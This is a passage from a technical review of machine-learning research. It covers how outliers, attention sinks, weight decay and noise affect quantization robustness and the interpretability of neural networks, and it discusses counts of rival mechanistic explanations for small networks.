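| 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 64.0 | 0.0064 |

A spike of 1,000 is enough to almost erase the token's own content, leaving a nearly constant vector that attention heads can detect in any text. A spike ten times larger changes little for the next block, so its exact size matters much less than the least significant digits of a fragile weight do.

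Sun, Canziani and colleagues found, however, that late blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of nearly the same size with the opposite sign. The largest spike in their baseline model is 3,818, so a mismatch of 0.1% between the two values would leave a remainder of about 3.8. Rotating the coordinates would not avoid the problem, because the two large vectors would still have to cancel. The direct damage would mostly affect predictions made at the few tokens with spikes.

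### Changes to architecture and optimizer

If heads produce outliers because they cannot add exactly nothing, giving them a way to do so should remove the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two. The first stretches the softmax slightly and clips the result:

```
clipped softmax(x) = clip( (1 + 0.03)·softmax(x) − 0.03,  0, 1 )
```

Any attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero and stops receiving a gradient, which ends the growth in step 4. In BERT, this reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20 and the perplexity after 8-bit rounding from about 1,300 to 4.55. The second method, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1.

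Clipping failed on OPT-125M, a small left-to-right model, where it raised the 8-bit perplexity from 21 to 37. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) propose an improved version of clipping that they say also works for left-to-right models. Gating worked on OPT-125M, cutting the largest activation from 340 to 9. In a version with 1.3 billion parameters, gating cut the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still well above the model's 12 without rounding.

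Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested similar changes at a larger scale. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
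| The same, with input normalization only for the attention scores | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function of each channel in place of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current activations | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |

Every alternative reduced the extreme values by at least a factor of seven without making the model worse. Only gating also removed most of the sinks, which supports the idea that sinks make up for a missing off switch. The other three designs kept their sinks. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) similarly found that a model whose attention mask forces a sink to form had a stronger sink than the baseline but much smaller activations. Extreme values are therefore one way to produce a sink, and the usual normalization encourages it.

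Adam may also help a few channels grow, because it rescales the update for each weight separately and so treats individual channels as special directions. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with Muon for most of the network. Muon breaks each gradient matrix into perpendicular directions and gives them all about the same strength, regardless of how they line up with the channels. They also gave each normalization layer a single scale instead of one per channel, and added matrices next to the embeddings to spread large values across channels.

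They measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and rises when a few values dominate. A value of 1,800 is what one would get if one activation in about 1,800 held all the variation. In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the results were:

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity, unrounded | Perplexity, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
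| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon alone | 1,575 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| Muon and both other changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Combining Muon with only one of the other changes left the kurtosis at 67 or 703, depending on the change, so changing the optimizer was not enough. The full combination also stayed free of outliers in a run on a trillion tokens, although attention sinks persisted in that run too.

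### Weight decay, noise and rounding

Weight decay limits extreme values but does not remove them. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, switching off decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, and perplexity rose slightly, from 10.1 to 10.4.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, examined the effect of decay strength in a model with 51 million parameters. Massive activations first grew and then declined, and stronger decay made the peak earlier and lower. They explain the peak as a balance. If m is the size of the activation, the push from Adam's updates shrinks as c/m, while the pull of decay grows as λm, so growth stops at

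```
m = √(c/λ)
```

The measured peaks closely followed this rule, under which halving the peak requires four times as much weight decay. If the rule also held for the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing its largest activation from 3,818 to 100 would take about 1,460 times the usual decay of 0.1, which would presumably ruin the model. The later decline has a different cause. At ordinary decay, the weights that write the activation kept growing even as the activation shrank, and McClendon and colleagues could not explain why.

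*Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, 2023) measured how several training choices affected the accuracy a model lost when rounded to eight bits, averaged over eight tasks. The models all had 6 billion parameters and the same architecture.

| Choice | Effect on the damage from 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.001 | Fell from 1.36% to 0.09% |
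| More dropout | Rose |
| Limiting the size of gradients (tested with weak decay) | Fell |
| Training in bf16 instead of fp16 | Fell |

Quantizing a 52-billion-parameter model trained with the best of these settings changed its average performance by less than 0.3%. OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, lost about 42% in an earlier test on fewer tasks.

Dropout is the closest these experiments come to testing noise injection in a large language model, and it increased the damage from quantization rather than reducing it. Dropout is multiplicative noise, so making a signal larger should not reduce the noise's relative effect. Ahmadian and colleagues do not explain the increase in damage, and they did not test additive noise.

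Fp16 and bf16 both use 16 bits, but bf16 keeps fewer significant digits and covers a much wider range. In one typical layer, the rounding error in the activations was 6.9 times as large in the model trained with fp16 as in the one trained with bf16, which suggests that coarse digits alone do not cause fragility. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical instability in fp16, where very small numbers more easily round to zero.

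Their experiments are better evidence about rounding damage than about outliers themselves. A standard count of outlier channels did not clearly track the damage, so they relied on other signs, such as the spread of the activations.

Training with rounded values can teach a network to tolerate outliers without preventing them. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) therefore applies quantization-aware training with learned clipping limits to each layer's inputs and adds a penalty on kurtosis to discourage outliers in its outputs. A model with a billion parameters, trained this way on 20 billion tokens with 4-bit weights and activations, was competitive with a 16-bit version. Because the penalty targets outliers directly, this result does not show that rounding alone would remove them.

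### Longer training and sensitivity to noise

A model may still be sensitive to changes in its weights after its extreme values are removed. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added Gaussian noise to the trained weights, scaling it to the spread of the initial weights. At any fixed noise level, perplexity increased more in models trained on more tokens.

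Longer training improved the unperturbed models but also made models more sensitive to noise. At first the improvement outweighed the added sensitivity, so the noisy models also got better. Beyond a certain point they got worse, and that point came earlier with stronger noise. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower task, produced the same pattern at a fixed learning rate.

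Springer and colleagues found signs of this in a larger model too. After fine-tuning, the billion-parameter OLMo-1B did more than 2% worse on several standard tests when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues also saw the damage from rounding increase as training went on.

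The learning rate (the step size η in earlier sections) may explain much of this. Large steps keep gradient descent out of sharp minima, so lowering η towards the end of training lets a network move into them. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that higher learning rates led to smaller quantization errors. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually, also gave smaller errors than a schedule that holds the rate steady before a final drop, so the whole schedule seems to matter.

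Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run of their small models, which rules out a different final rate as the cause. But with a cosine schedule, a longer run also includes more training at low rates. The rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in their shortest run and 26 billion in their longest. Their experiments therefore do not separate the effect of training length from the effect of time spent at low rates.

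The rescaling problem also affects the noise test. When normalization follows a layer, shrinking all of the layer's weights can leave the model's outputs unchanged but make noise of a fixed size more harmful. Some of the extra sensitivity could therefore come from such changes in scale rather than from a more delicate computation.

The size of massive activations can even move in the opposite direction. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter runs cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848, which fits the rise and decline that McClendon and colleagues observed. By contrast, *S2D* (2026) reports that outliers grew across three image encoders with progressively more training, from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, though their training objectives also differ. In language models, at least, a smaller maximum activation is not a reliable sign of a less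 fragile network.

### Readability with and without outliers

The mechanism behind massive activations is fairly easy to describe. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether these activations appear. When the channel's value rises far enough in some models, or falls far enough in others, the block's output approaches a quadratic formula involving a few columns of one weight matrix. These findings, together with the near-constant size of the massive activations, provide something close to an equivalent program for this part of the model.

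The individual channels are less meaningful. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, and found that their three largest sink channels had none in common. The sink also depends on several channels together. At one point in training, silencing any one of the top three reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while silencing all three reduced it by 0.08. A label such as "the sink channel" would therefore apply to only one trained model and describe only part of its mechanism.

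It is also unsettled what the sinks are for. Bondarenko and colleagues say that sinks let a head do nothing, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. McClendon and colleagues test a third explanation, that large activations weaken the gradients that build up at the sink during training. In their ablations, the gradient was roughly inversely proportional to the overall size of the sink token's activations, as this explanation predicts. All three explanations may be right, because the first two concern the model's outputs and the third concerns its training.

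Removing outliers does not necessarily make a model easier to interpret. QuaRot's rotation leaves the model's computation unchanged, but each new channel mixes many old ones. Park and colleagues' method could have a milder version of this drawback, because individual channels may be less likely to have distinct meanings if training no longer favors them.

Gated attention more plausibly improves readability, because a gate close to zero shows directly that a head is inactive. In a standard model, a reader has to know that strong attention to a comma with a small value vector also means the head is inactive.

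The matched models from Park and colleagues and from Sun, Canziani and colleagues would be well suited to testing whether models without outliers have simpler circuits or clearer neurons. The published comparisons of these models cover only quantization, perplexity and attention. The same question remains open for low-precision training, including for the 4-bit model trained with a kurtosis penalty. One test could train sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that are each active only occasionally, on both models in a pair. Comparing these features would be fairer than comparing single channels, because rotating the activations changes what each channel holds without changing which features a sparse autoencoder can find.

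## How many explanations fit a regularized small network

Researchers published one clear account of the automata inside noise-trained recurrent networks and one of the circular mechanism for modular addition, but they did not count how many other accounts would have passed the same tests. If hundreds would have, the published account partly reflects its author's choice. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made this count in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks small enough to search exhaustively.

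Their networks take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and pass them through two hidden layers of k units. They learn logic gates such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1. Training stops when the mean squared error falls below 0.001 per gate.

### Four things to count

Méloux and colleagues search from two directions. The circuit-first search finds a part of the network that does the whole job, then asks what its units mean. The algorithm-first search takes a logical formula and looks for units that play the roles in it. Together they produce four counts:

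- A circuit is what remains after deleting some units and connections, and it is perfect if it still gives the right answer for every input. A network with k = 3 and one output has 18 connections, so there are about 262,000 ways to keep or delete them. If one hidden unit is superfluous, the network with it and the network without it are two perfect circuits.
- An interpretation of a circuit assigns a logic gate to every unit. It treats a unit's low activations as 0 and its high ones as 1, and the gate has to produce these values from the values assigned to the previous layer.
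- An algorithm is a formula for the target gate, built from AND, OR and NOT. For XOR, one formula is "at least one, and not both". Up to a depth of three, there are 56.
- A mapping says which units stand for which parts of the formula.

The test of a mapping swaps activations between inputs. For example, if a unit is supposed to stand for "not both", the test first runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1, where "not both" is false, and records the unit's activation. It then runs the network on 0 and 1 while holding the unit at the recorded value. In the formula, "at least one" is now true and "not both" is false, so the output should be 0. A mapping is perfect if the network and formula agree for all 16 pairs of inputs, for every part of the formula. The published counts include only minimal mappings, a technical condition that removes near-duplicates.

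In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also tried two formulas by hand and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each formula.

### Twenty-four interpretations of one circuit

These totals make the networks look hopelessly ambiguous, but a worked example in the appendix suggests that many of the rivals are close relatives. It lists all 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit with two units in each hidden layer. Call the units a and b in the first layer, and c and d in the second. The listed thresholds imply that every unit has three levels of activation:

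| Unit | Lowest for | In between for | Highest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Two ones | One one | No ones |
| b | Two ones | One one | No ones |
| c | One one | No ones | Two ones |
| d | Two ones | No ones | One one |

A logic gate has only two values, so an interpretation has to split the three levels in one of two places. Splitting a's levels below the middle makes it a "not both" gate, and splitting above the middle makes it a "neither" gate. The same is true of b. The two units need different splits so that the next layer can tell all three cases apart, which leaves two options for the pair. The second layer has three workable pairs of splits, so there are six interpretations in all.

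The remaining factor of four comes from combinations that never occur. If a means "not both" and b means "neither", b cannot be 1 while a is 0. Two gates that differ only in that case, such as "a or b" and "a" alone, fit the second layer equally well. Each set of splits allows four such variants, which gives 24.

Within each set of four, the interpretations assign the same value to every unit for every input. The six sets give the units different meanings, but a single account with three levels would cover them all, in which a and b fall as the number of ones rises and the second layer picks out the middle case. Much of the ambiguity in this circuit therefore comes from requiring every unit to be binary. The formulas have a similar problem, since two of the four (out of 56) that fitted this network, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same units with the meanings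 of 0 and 1 reversed.

Choosing between circuits is a more serious problem, because this network has 59 perfect circuits and relabelling cannot make two different sets of units identical.

### What input noise changed

To test the effect of noise, Méloux and colleagues trained one group of networks on exact inputs and another on inputs with added Gaussian noise, which they write as N(0, 0.1). If 0.1 is the standard deviation, a noisy 0 passes the halfway mark to 1 only about once in 3.5 million draws, so the task stays unambiguous. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one if noise had no effect.

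| Average per network | Exact inputs | Noisy inputs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 | < 0.001 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 | < 0.001 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 | < 0.001 |
| Algorithms | 2.70 | 2.56 | 0.766 |
| Minimal mappings per algorithm | 2.84 | 3.05 | 0.617 |
| Total mappings | 9.86 | 9.89 | 0.959 |

(The paper's main text describes the basic setup as noisy, but the appendix with this comparison says that it had no noise.)

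Noise nearly halved the number of circuits but multiplied the number of interpretations per circuit by seven. The algorithm-first counts barely changed. If a network is easier to interpret when fewer explanations fit it, noise made these networks harder to interpret or made no difference, depending on whether the search started from circuits or from algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues do not explain why two of the counts moved in opposite directions. Circuit size is a plausible reason, because they note that the number of interpretations grows exponentially with the size of a circuit. If every unit can be read in two ways, independently of the others, ten circuits of four units have 10 × 2⁴ = 160 interpretations, while five circuits of six units have 5 × 2⁶ = 320. Noise would likewise produce fewer circuits but more interpretations if it spread the networks' computation over more units, so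 that the smallest circuits stopped working and larger ones remained.

The averages give this some support. For the noisy networks, the product of the averages, 28.6 × 16,400, is about 469,000, well above the actual total of 285,000, because networks with fewer circuits tended to have more interpretations per circuit. The search also skipped any circuit that kept 70% or more of the network's components, so all the circuit-first counts are lower bounds, and a shift towards larger circuits would have excluded some of them from the count. Comparing circuit sizes in the two groups would test this directly.

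### Input noise is a poor substitute for weight noise

The experiment says little about fragile solutions, because noise on the inputs passes through cancelling terms together. For the pair of weights 101 and 100,

```
101·(x + n) − 100·(x + n)  =  x + n
```

A single weight of 1 gives exactly the same result. Input noise therefore does not penalize the cancellation, whereas 1% multiplicative weight noise was enough to swamp the signal.

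Input noise penalises how steeply the output changes with the inputs. This depends only on the function the network computes, so fragile and robust implementations of the same function receive the same penalty. Weight noise penalises how steeply the output changes with each weight, which does depend on the implementation. Independent noise on hidden activations would also distinguish fragile implementations from robust ones, because it disturbs each cancelling term differently.

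The noise experiment shows that a network can become more tolerant of disturbed inputs without having fewer valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues did not test weight noise or weight decay, so it is unknown whether either would reduce the number of explanations.

### Size, workload and training data

Network size had a much larger effect than noise. As k rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A training pressure that removes whole units could therefore reduce the number of explanations more than one that only makes the existing units sturdier. SAM, for example, left only 10 of a student network's 100 units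 active, but nobody has counted that network's explanations.

Networks with k = 3 learned between one and six gates at once, using the same hidden units. The number of explanations also fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no significant change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected the decrease, reasoning that a network learning more gates might use a smaller part of itself for each one.

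The ambiguity is not simply a result of imperfect training. Lowering the stopping loss from 0.1 to 0.000001 made little difference. The number of algorithms fell modestly once the stopping loss reached 0.00001, the number of mappings per algorithm did not change, and the circuit-first counts differed only at 0.1, where they were lower. Some randomly initialised networks happened to compute a logic gate without any training, and these too had several explanations.

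The effect of unequal training data partly resembled that of noise. When the four input pairs appeared equally often, networks had fewer circuits and more interpretations per circuit than when some pairs were rare. Unlike with noise, the total number of interpretations was also lower. Only the direction of these trends is informative, because the fitted line predicts a negative number of circuits for perfectly balanced data.

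The problem persists in a somewhat larger network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate the circuits of the whole network, but they found 3,209 in its last layers alone. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

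### Does it matter if the explanation is not unique?

Méloux and colleagues propose that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If someone does want a unique explanation, they doubt that choosing the smallest circuit will provide it, because simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest stricter causal tests that would also require a justification for every component an explanation leaves out.

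Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that many accounts can fit one network and ask an easier question, which is whether two networks share an interpretation. Their method never has to state what that interpretation is:

1. Make a variant of the first network by altering components that play no part in its behaviour on the task. The variant should share the original's interpretation.
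2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the variant's hidden activations into those of the original, and into those of the second network.
3. Record which of the two is closer to the variant. Repeat with many variants of both networks.

If the interpretations differ, a variant should always be closer to its own original, and the score is 0. If they match, each network should be closer about half the time, and the score is 1.

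Sun and Toneva checked the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed four ways of doing this by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same interpretation scored high. Pairs of different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting method and a counting method averaged 0.01. The score thus seems to capture degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

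However, the first step can reintroduce the ambiguity, because a component outside one perfect circuit may be part of another. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, so the method's result might depend on which one the researcher starts with.

The comparison could still help in studying regularization by showing whether networks trained with and without weight noise work in the same way. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks and found that those trained on the same task can perform equally well with very different internal solutions. A training pressure could make such networks more alike without changing how many explanations fit each one.

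### A 432-parameter network that nobody has fully explained

Logic-gate networks have too many valid explanations, but slightly larger networks can lack a complete one. ARC's M(16,10), a larger relative of M(2,2), finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. It has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and is 95.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Training included a small amount of weight decay.

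Five of the neurons have only a few strong connections, and ARC can say approximately what they do. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 follow these rules, where x is the latest input and the values on the right come from the previous step:

```
h₂ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄)
h₄ ← ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)
```

Together they track the largest input so far. With the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the pair (h₂, h₄) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and its sum is 3, then 5, then 5. (If every input so far is negative, the sum is zero.)

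Neurons 6 and 7 compare this record with the latest input:

```
h₆ ← ReLU(h₂ − x)
h₇ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x)
```

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest input and the latest one, so after the same three inputs h₇ is 5 - 2 = 3. Neuron 6 holds the same gap but leaves out the second-newest input, the 5, so h₆ is 3 - 2 = 1. Since h₆ is smaller than h₇, the 5 was the largest input, and adding the latest input, 2, to h₆ gives the second-largest, 3. Neuron 1 works like neuron 6 but leaves out the third-newest input.

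ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. It uses the same architecture, with 22 hidden neurons and 726 parameters. This readable version is more accurate than the trained network but about two-thirds larger.

Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The account of the five sparse neurons rounds weights to 0, +1 and -1, and ARC has not worked out how much the rounding matters. Small rounding errors can build up over ten steps. If the weights that carry the maximum forward were 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum seen at the first step would shrink to 83% of its value by the last.

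### What would count as a full explanation

ARC's standard is much stricter than requiring a consistent set of labels. It requires an estimate of the network's accuracy that follows from the weights. One way ARC scores the estimate is surprise accounting, the count of coincidences it also applied to M(2,2). Partial explanations earn some credit under this method. In ARC's example of a logic circuit that always outputs TRUE, noticing only that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit to state. An OR of random inputs is true three times in four, so 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, of surprise remains. The total is 107 bits, compared with 256 for no explanation and 23 for the full one.

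Understanding is complete when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. This number is at most the information in the weights, which is 13,824 bits for M(16,10) at 32 bits per weight. Checking every linear region separately, as ARC did for M(2,2), would take far more bits than that. An explanation can meet this standard without being insightful. If a network has memorized a list, a lookup table is good enough as long as no other explanation has lower surprise.

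Surprise accounting could rank some of the rival explanations of a logic-gate network, because an explanation with more coincidences takes more bits. It would probably leave ties, since two explanations that differ only on combinations that never occur make the same prediction for every input and may need the same number of choices.

The other way to score an estimate is to compare it with random testing. A thousand random sequences are enough to measure the accuracy of M(16,10) to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to derive an estimate from the weights that is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation, and says that success would be a major breakthrough. To guard against lucky guesses, it proposes adding enough noise to the trained weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the estimate's error over many noisy copies.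 Here weight noise tests the explanation instead of shaping the network, since a correct account of the mechanism should also predict how much each disturbance lowers the accuracy.

No one appears to have explained the network completely yet. Keane, who took up the challenge in an online discussion, sorted its neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons and three special cases. Keane agrees with ARC that neuron 7 compares the latest input with the running maximum, but says there is more to the network than this account covers.

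M(16,10) shows that a little weight decay is not enough to make a small network readable. It does not show whether decay helped, because ARC describes no matching network trained without it. The five sparsely connected neurons might be simple because of decay, or they might have formed anyway. ARC has released five more networks with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds. These could be compared with networks trained from the same seeds in the same way, but without decay.

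## Noise, weight decay and features shared between neurons

The five neurons that ARC could describe in M(16,10) each did roughly one job, but a single neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated features, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes. A feature is a property of the input, such as a shape or a topic. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several features polysemantic and a neuron that responds to only one monosemantic. One cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

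### Two features on one neuron

Take two features, x₁ and x₂, that are usually zero and otherwise lie between 0 and 1. One neuron can store both if they push it in opposite directions:

```
h = x₁ − x₂      estimate of x₁ = ReLU(h)      estimate of x₂ = ReLU(−h)
```

If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and both estimates are right. If x₂ is also present, at 0.5, h falls to 0.3. The estimates are then 0.3 and 0, each too low by 0.5. This error, called interference, always equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂.

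Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The alternative to sharing is to store x₁ alone and always estimate x₂ as zero. The average squared errors, added over both estimates, are

```
sharing the neuron:    p²/3
storing x₁ alone:      p/3
```

With p = 0.01, sharing cuts the error a hundredfold, because the features clash on only one input in 10,000.

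Noise on the neuron changes this comparison. When both features are absent, the shared neuron turns any noise into a false report of one feature or the other, at an average cost of s², where s is the noise's standard deviation. A neuron that stores only x₁ ignores negative noise and pays half as much. For noise that is small compared with the features, sharing beats storing x₁ alone only if

```
s² < 2p/3
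```

For p = 0.01, the limit is a noise level of about 0.08. Above it, a network with no spare neuron does better if it stops representing x₂ altogether, which leaves the neuron representing only one feature.

If a second neuron is available, noise can favour giving each feature its own neuron. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and each neuron's output must stay between -1 and +1. A shared neuron needs three levels (-1, 0 and +1), so noise of 0.5 can cause a misreading. A neuron with one feature needs only the levels -1 and +1, and tolerates noise of up to 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, the shared neuron misreads its middle level about 4.6% of the time, while the dedicated neuron misreads its level about 0.003% of the time.

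But the network could also use the free neuron to copy a feature it already represents. Averaging k neurons that carry the same signal with independent noise divides the noise variance by k. Noise can therefore push a network towards separate features, fewer features or several copies of the most important ones, and only experiments can show which effect is strongest.

### Sharing by accident

Features can also end up sharing a neuron when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. trace this to the random initial weights, which may happen to connect two features most strongly to the same neuron. Training then strengthens the overlap. They call the result incidental polysemanticity and show that both regularization and noise in the neurons can cause it.

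The regularized case works through a penalty that favours sparse activations. The penalty leaves each feature on one neuron, usually the one with the strongest initial connection. With m neurons, two features pick the same one with probability 1/m. If they push it in the same direction, they interfere, and training moves one of them away. If they push in opposite directions, ReLU keeps them apart as in the example above, and the overlap stays. For n features, this gives about

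```
n² / (4m)   shared neurons
```

With 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Simulations over this range of sizes agreed well with the formula. But each training input contained only one feature, so the shared neurons never caused an error. If features often occurred together, interference would cause errors that training could reduce by giving the features separate neurons.

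Whether noise has the same effect depends on its distribution. Suppose a network reads a feature from several linear neurons with weights wₖ whose squares add up to 1, and each neuron has independent noise of variance s². The variance of the resulting error is s² however the weights are spread. Larger errors do depend on the spread:

```
mean of error⁴ = s⁴·(3 + κ·Σwₖ⁴)
```

Here κ is the noise's excess kurtosis, which is zero for Gaussian noise, -2 for noise that is always +s or -s, and positive for noise with frequent extreme values. The sum Σwₖ⁴ is 1 if the feature sits on one neuron and smaller if it is spread over several. When large errors are especially harmful, for example by pushing a later ReLU over its threshold, noise with negative κ favours putting each feature on a single neuron, noise with positive κ favours spreading it out, and Gaussian noise favours neither. Putting each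 feature on a single neuron doesn't guarantee a readable network, because two features can then land on the same neuron by chance.

The two causes are hard to tell apart. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), mixed responses alone do not reveal why a neuron is mixed. To show that a layer holds more features than it has neurons, researchers must recover more features than neurons. Mixed responses can also mislead in language models, where inputs with different meanings may activate a neuron because they share a word (*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, 2026). For example, a neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks may just detect the word "bank".

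### Sparse codes from noisy inputs

The best evidence that noise can make neurons more selective comes from adding noise to the inputs. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, with each image represented either as raw pixels or as 256 numbers computed by another network. The stronger the noise, the fewer neurons responded to any one image.

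A ReLU neuron blocks most of the noise in its input when that input is well below zero. It passes on about 96% of the noise's mean square when the input is two standard deviations of the noise above zero, half at zero, and only 0.6% at two standard deviations below. Training therefore gives the neurons negative biases, which keep them off unless their feature is clearly present. When a neuron turns on, its input should rise well above zero so that noise cannot switch it off again.

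Bricken and colleagues also explain that the neurons specialise because two neurons with similar incoming weights receive similar noise, so their errors add up in the output. Weights that pick out different parts of the image avoid this. Larger incoming weights do not help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. In the networks trained on pixels, many neurons became detectors for edges or small spots, much like cells in the visual systems of animals.

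The steepness penalty that approximates small input noise does not explain this result. When Bricken and colleagues trained with that penalty alone, neither sparse activations nor edge detectors appeared.

Noise can make a network sparser without reducing its accuracy. In a classifier trained on the image summaries, noise of 0.3 cut the share of active neurons from 66% to 45%, and accuracy after removing the noise was 94.3%, versus 93.4% for a network trained without noise. The researchers also trained small language models with noise in front of each feed-forward block. At a noise level of 3, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. The sparsity remained after they switched the noise off.

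Several conditions limit the result:

- Networks with tanh or logistic units did not become sparse, because saturated units escape noise whether they are fully on or fully off.
- When the noise entered only in front of a deeper layer of a three-layer network, the earlier weights and biases grew very large and drowned it out. This is the same escape that Borras and colleagues measured.
- In AlexNet, an older image classifier, noise on the pixels lowered validation accuracy from 82% to about 62%, and the apparent sparsity came from neurons that never fired at all.
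- Plain stochastic gradient descent sometimes found a solution on the easier dataset in which about half the neurons stayed active.

Label noise can also produce sparse activations. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports this in networks ranging from a single neuron to a 20-layer image classifier, and finds that the exact form of the noise matters little.

A sparsely active neuron may still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. If it responds to ten, each present in 0.5% of inputs, it is active only about 5% of the time. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity, but they measured how often neurons fire and what their weights look like, not how many features each neuron responds to.

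### Where the noise enters

The effect of adding noise inside a network depends on how the noise varies with a neuron's activation. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) studied networks that reconstruct their input through one hidden layer. If the output layer is linear and the noise is independent for each neuron, the noise adds a penalty to the squared error, with one term for each neuron. In the table, h is a neuron's activation, ‖w‖ is the length of its outgoing weight vector and f′ is the slope of its activation function.

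| Noise | Penalty for each neuron | What training can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, added to the activation | s²·‖w‖² | Outgoing weights |
| Variance equal to the activation | h·‖w‖² | Activations, many of them to zero |
| Dropout that keeps a neuron with probability q | q(1 − q)·h²·‖w‖² | The neuron's contribution to the output |
| Fixed size, before the activation function | About s²·f′²·‖w‖² | The slope, by moving to a flat part |

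The noise in the second row directly favours sparse activations. The noise in the first row amounts to weight decay on the outgoing weights, which is why Poole and colleagues found it of little use for learning features in this kind of network. (They also derived a penalty for input noise, but Bricken and colleagues found errors in that derivation, which the original authors confirmed.)

Every penalty in the table also favors duplicating neurons. Replacing a neuron with two identical ones, each with half the outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. Each copy's penalty is a quarter of the original, so the total falls by half.

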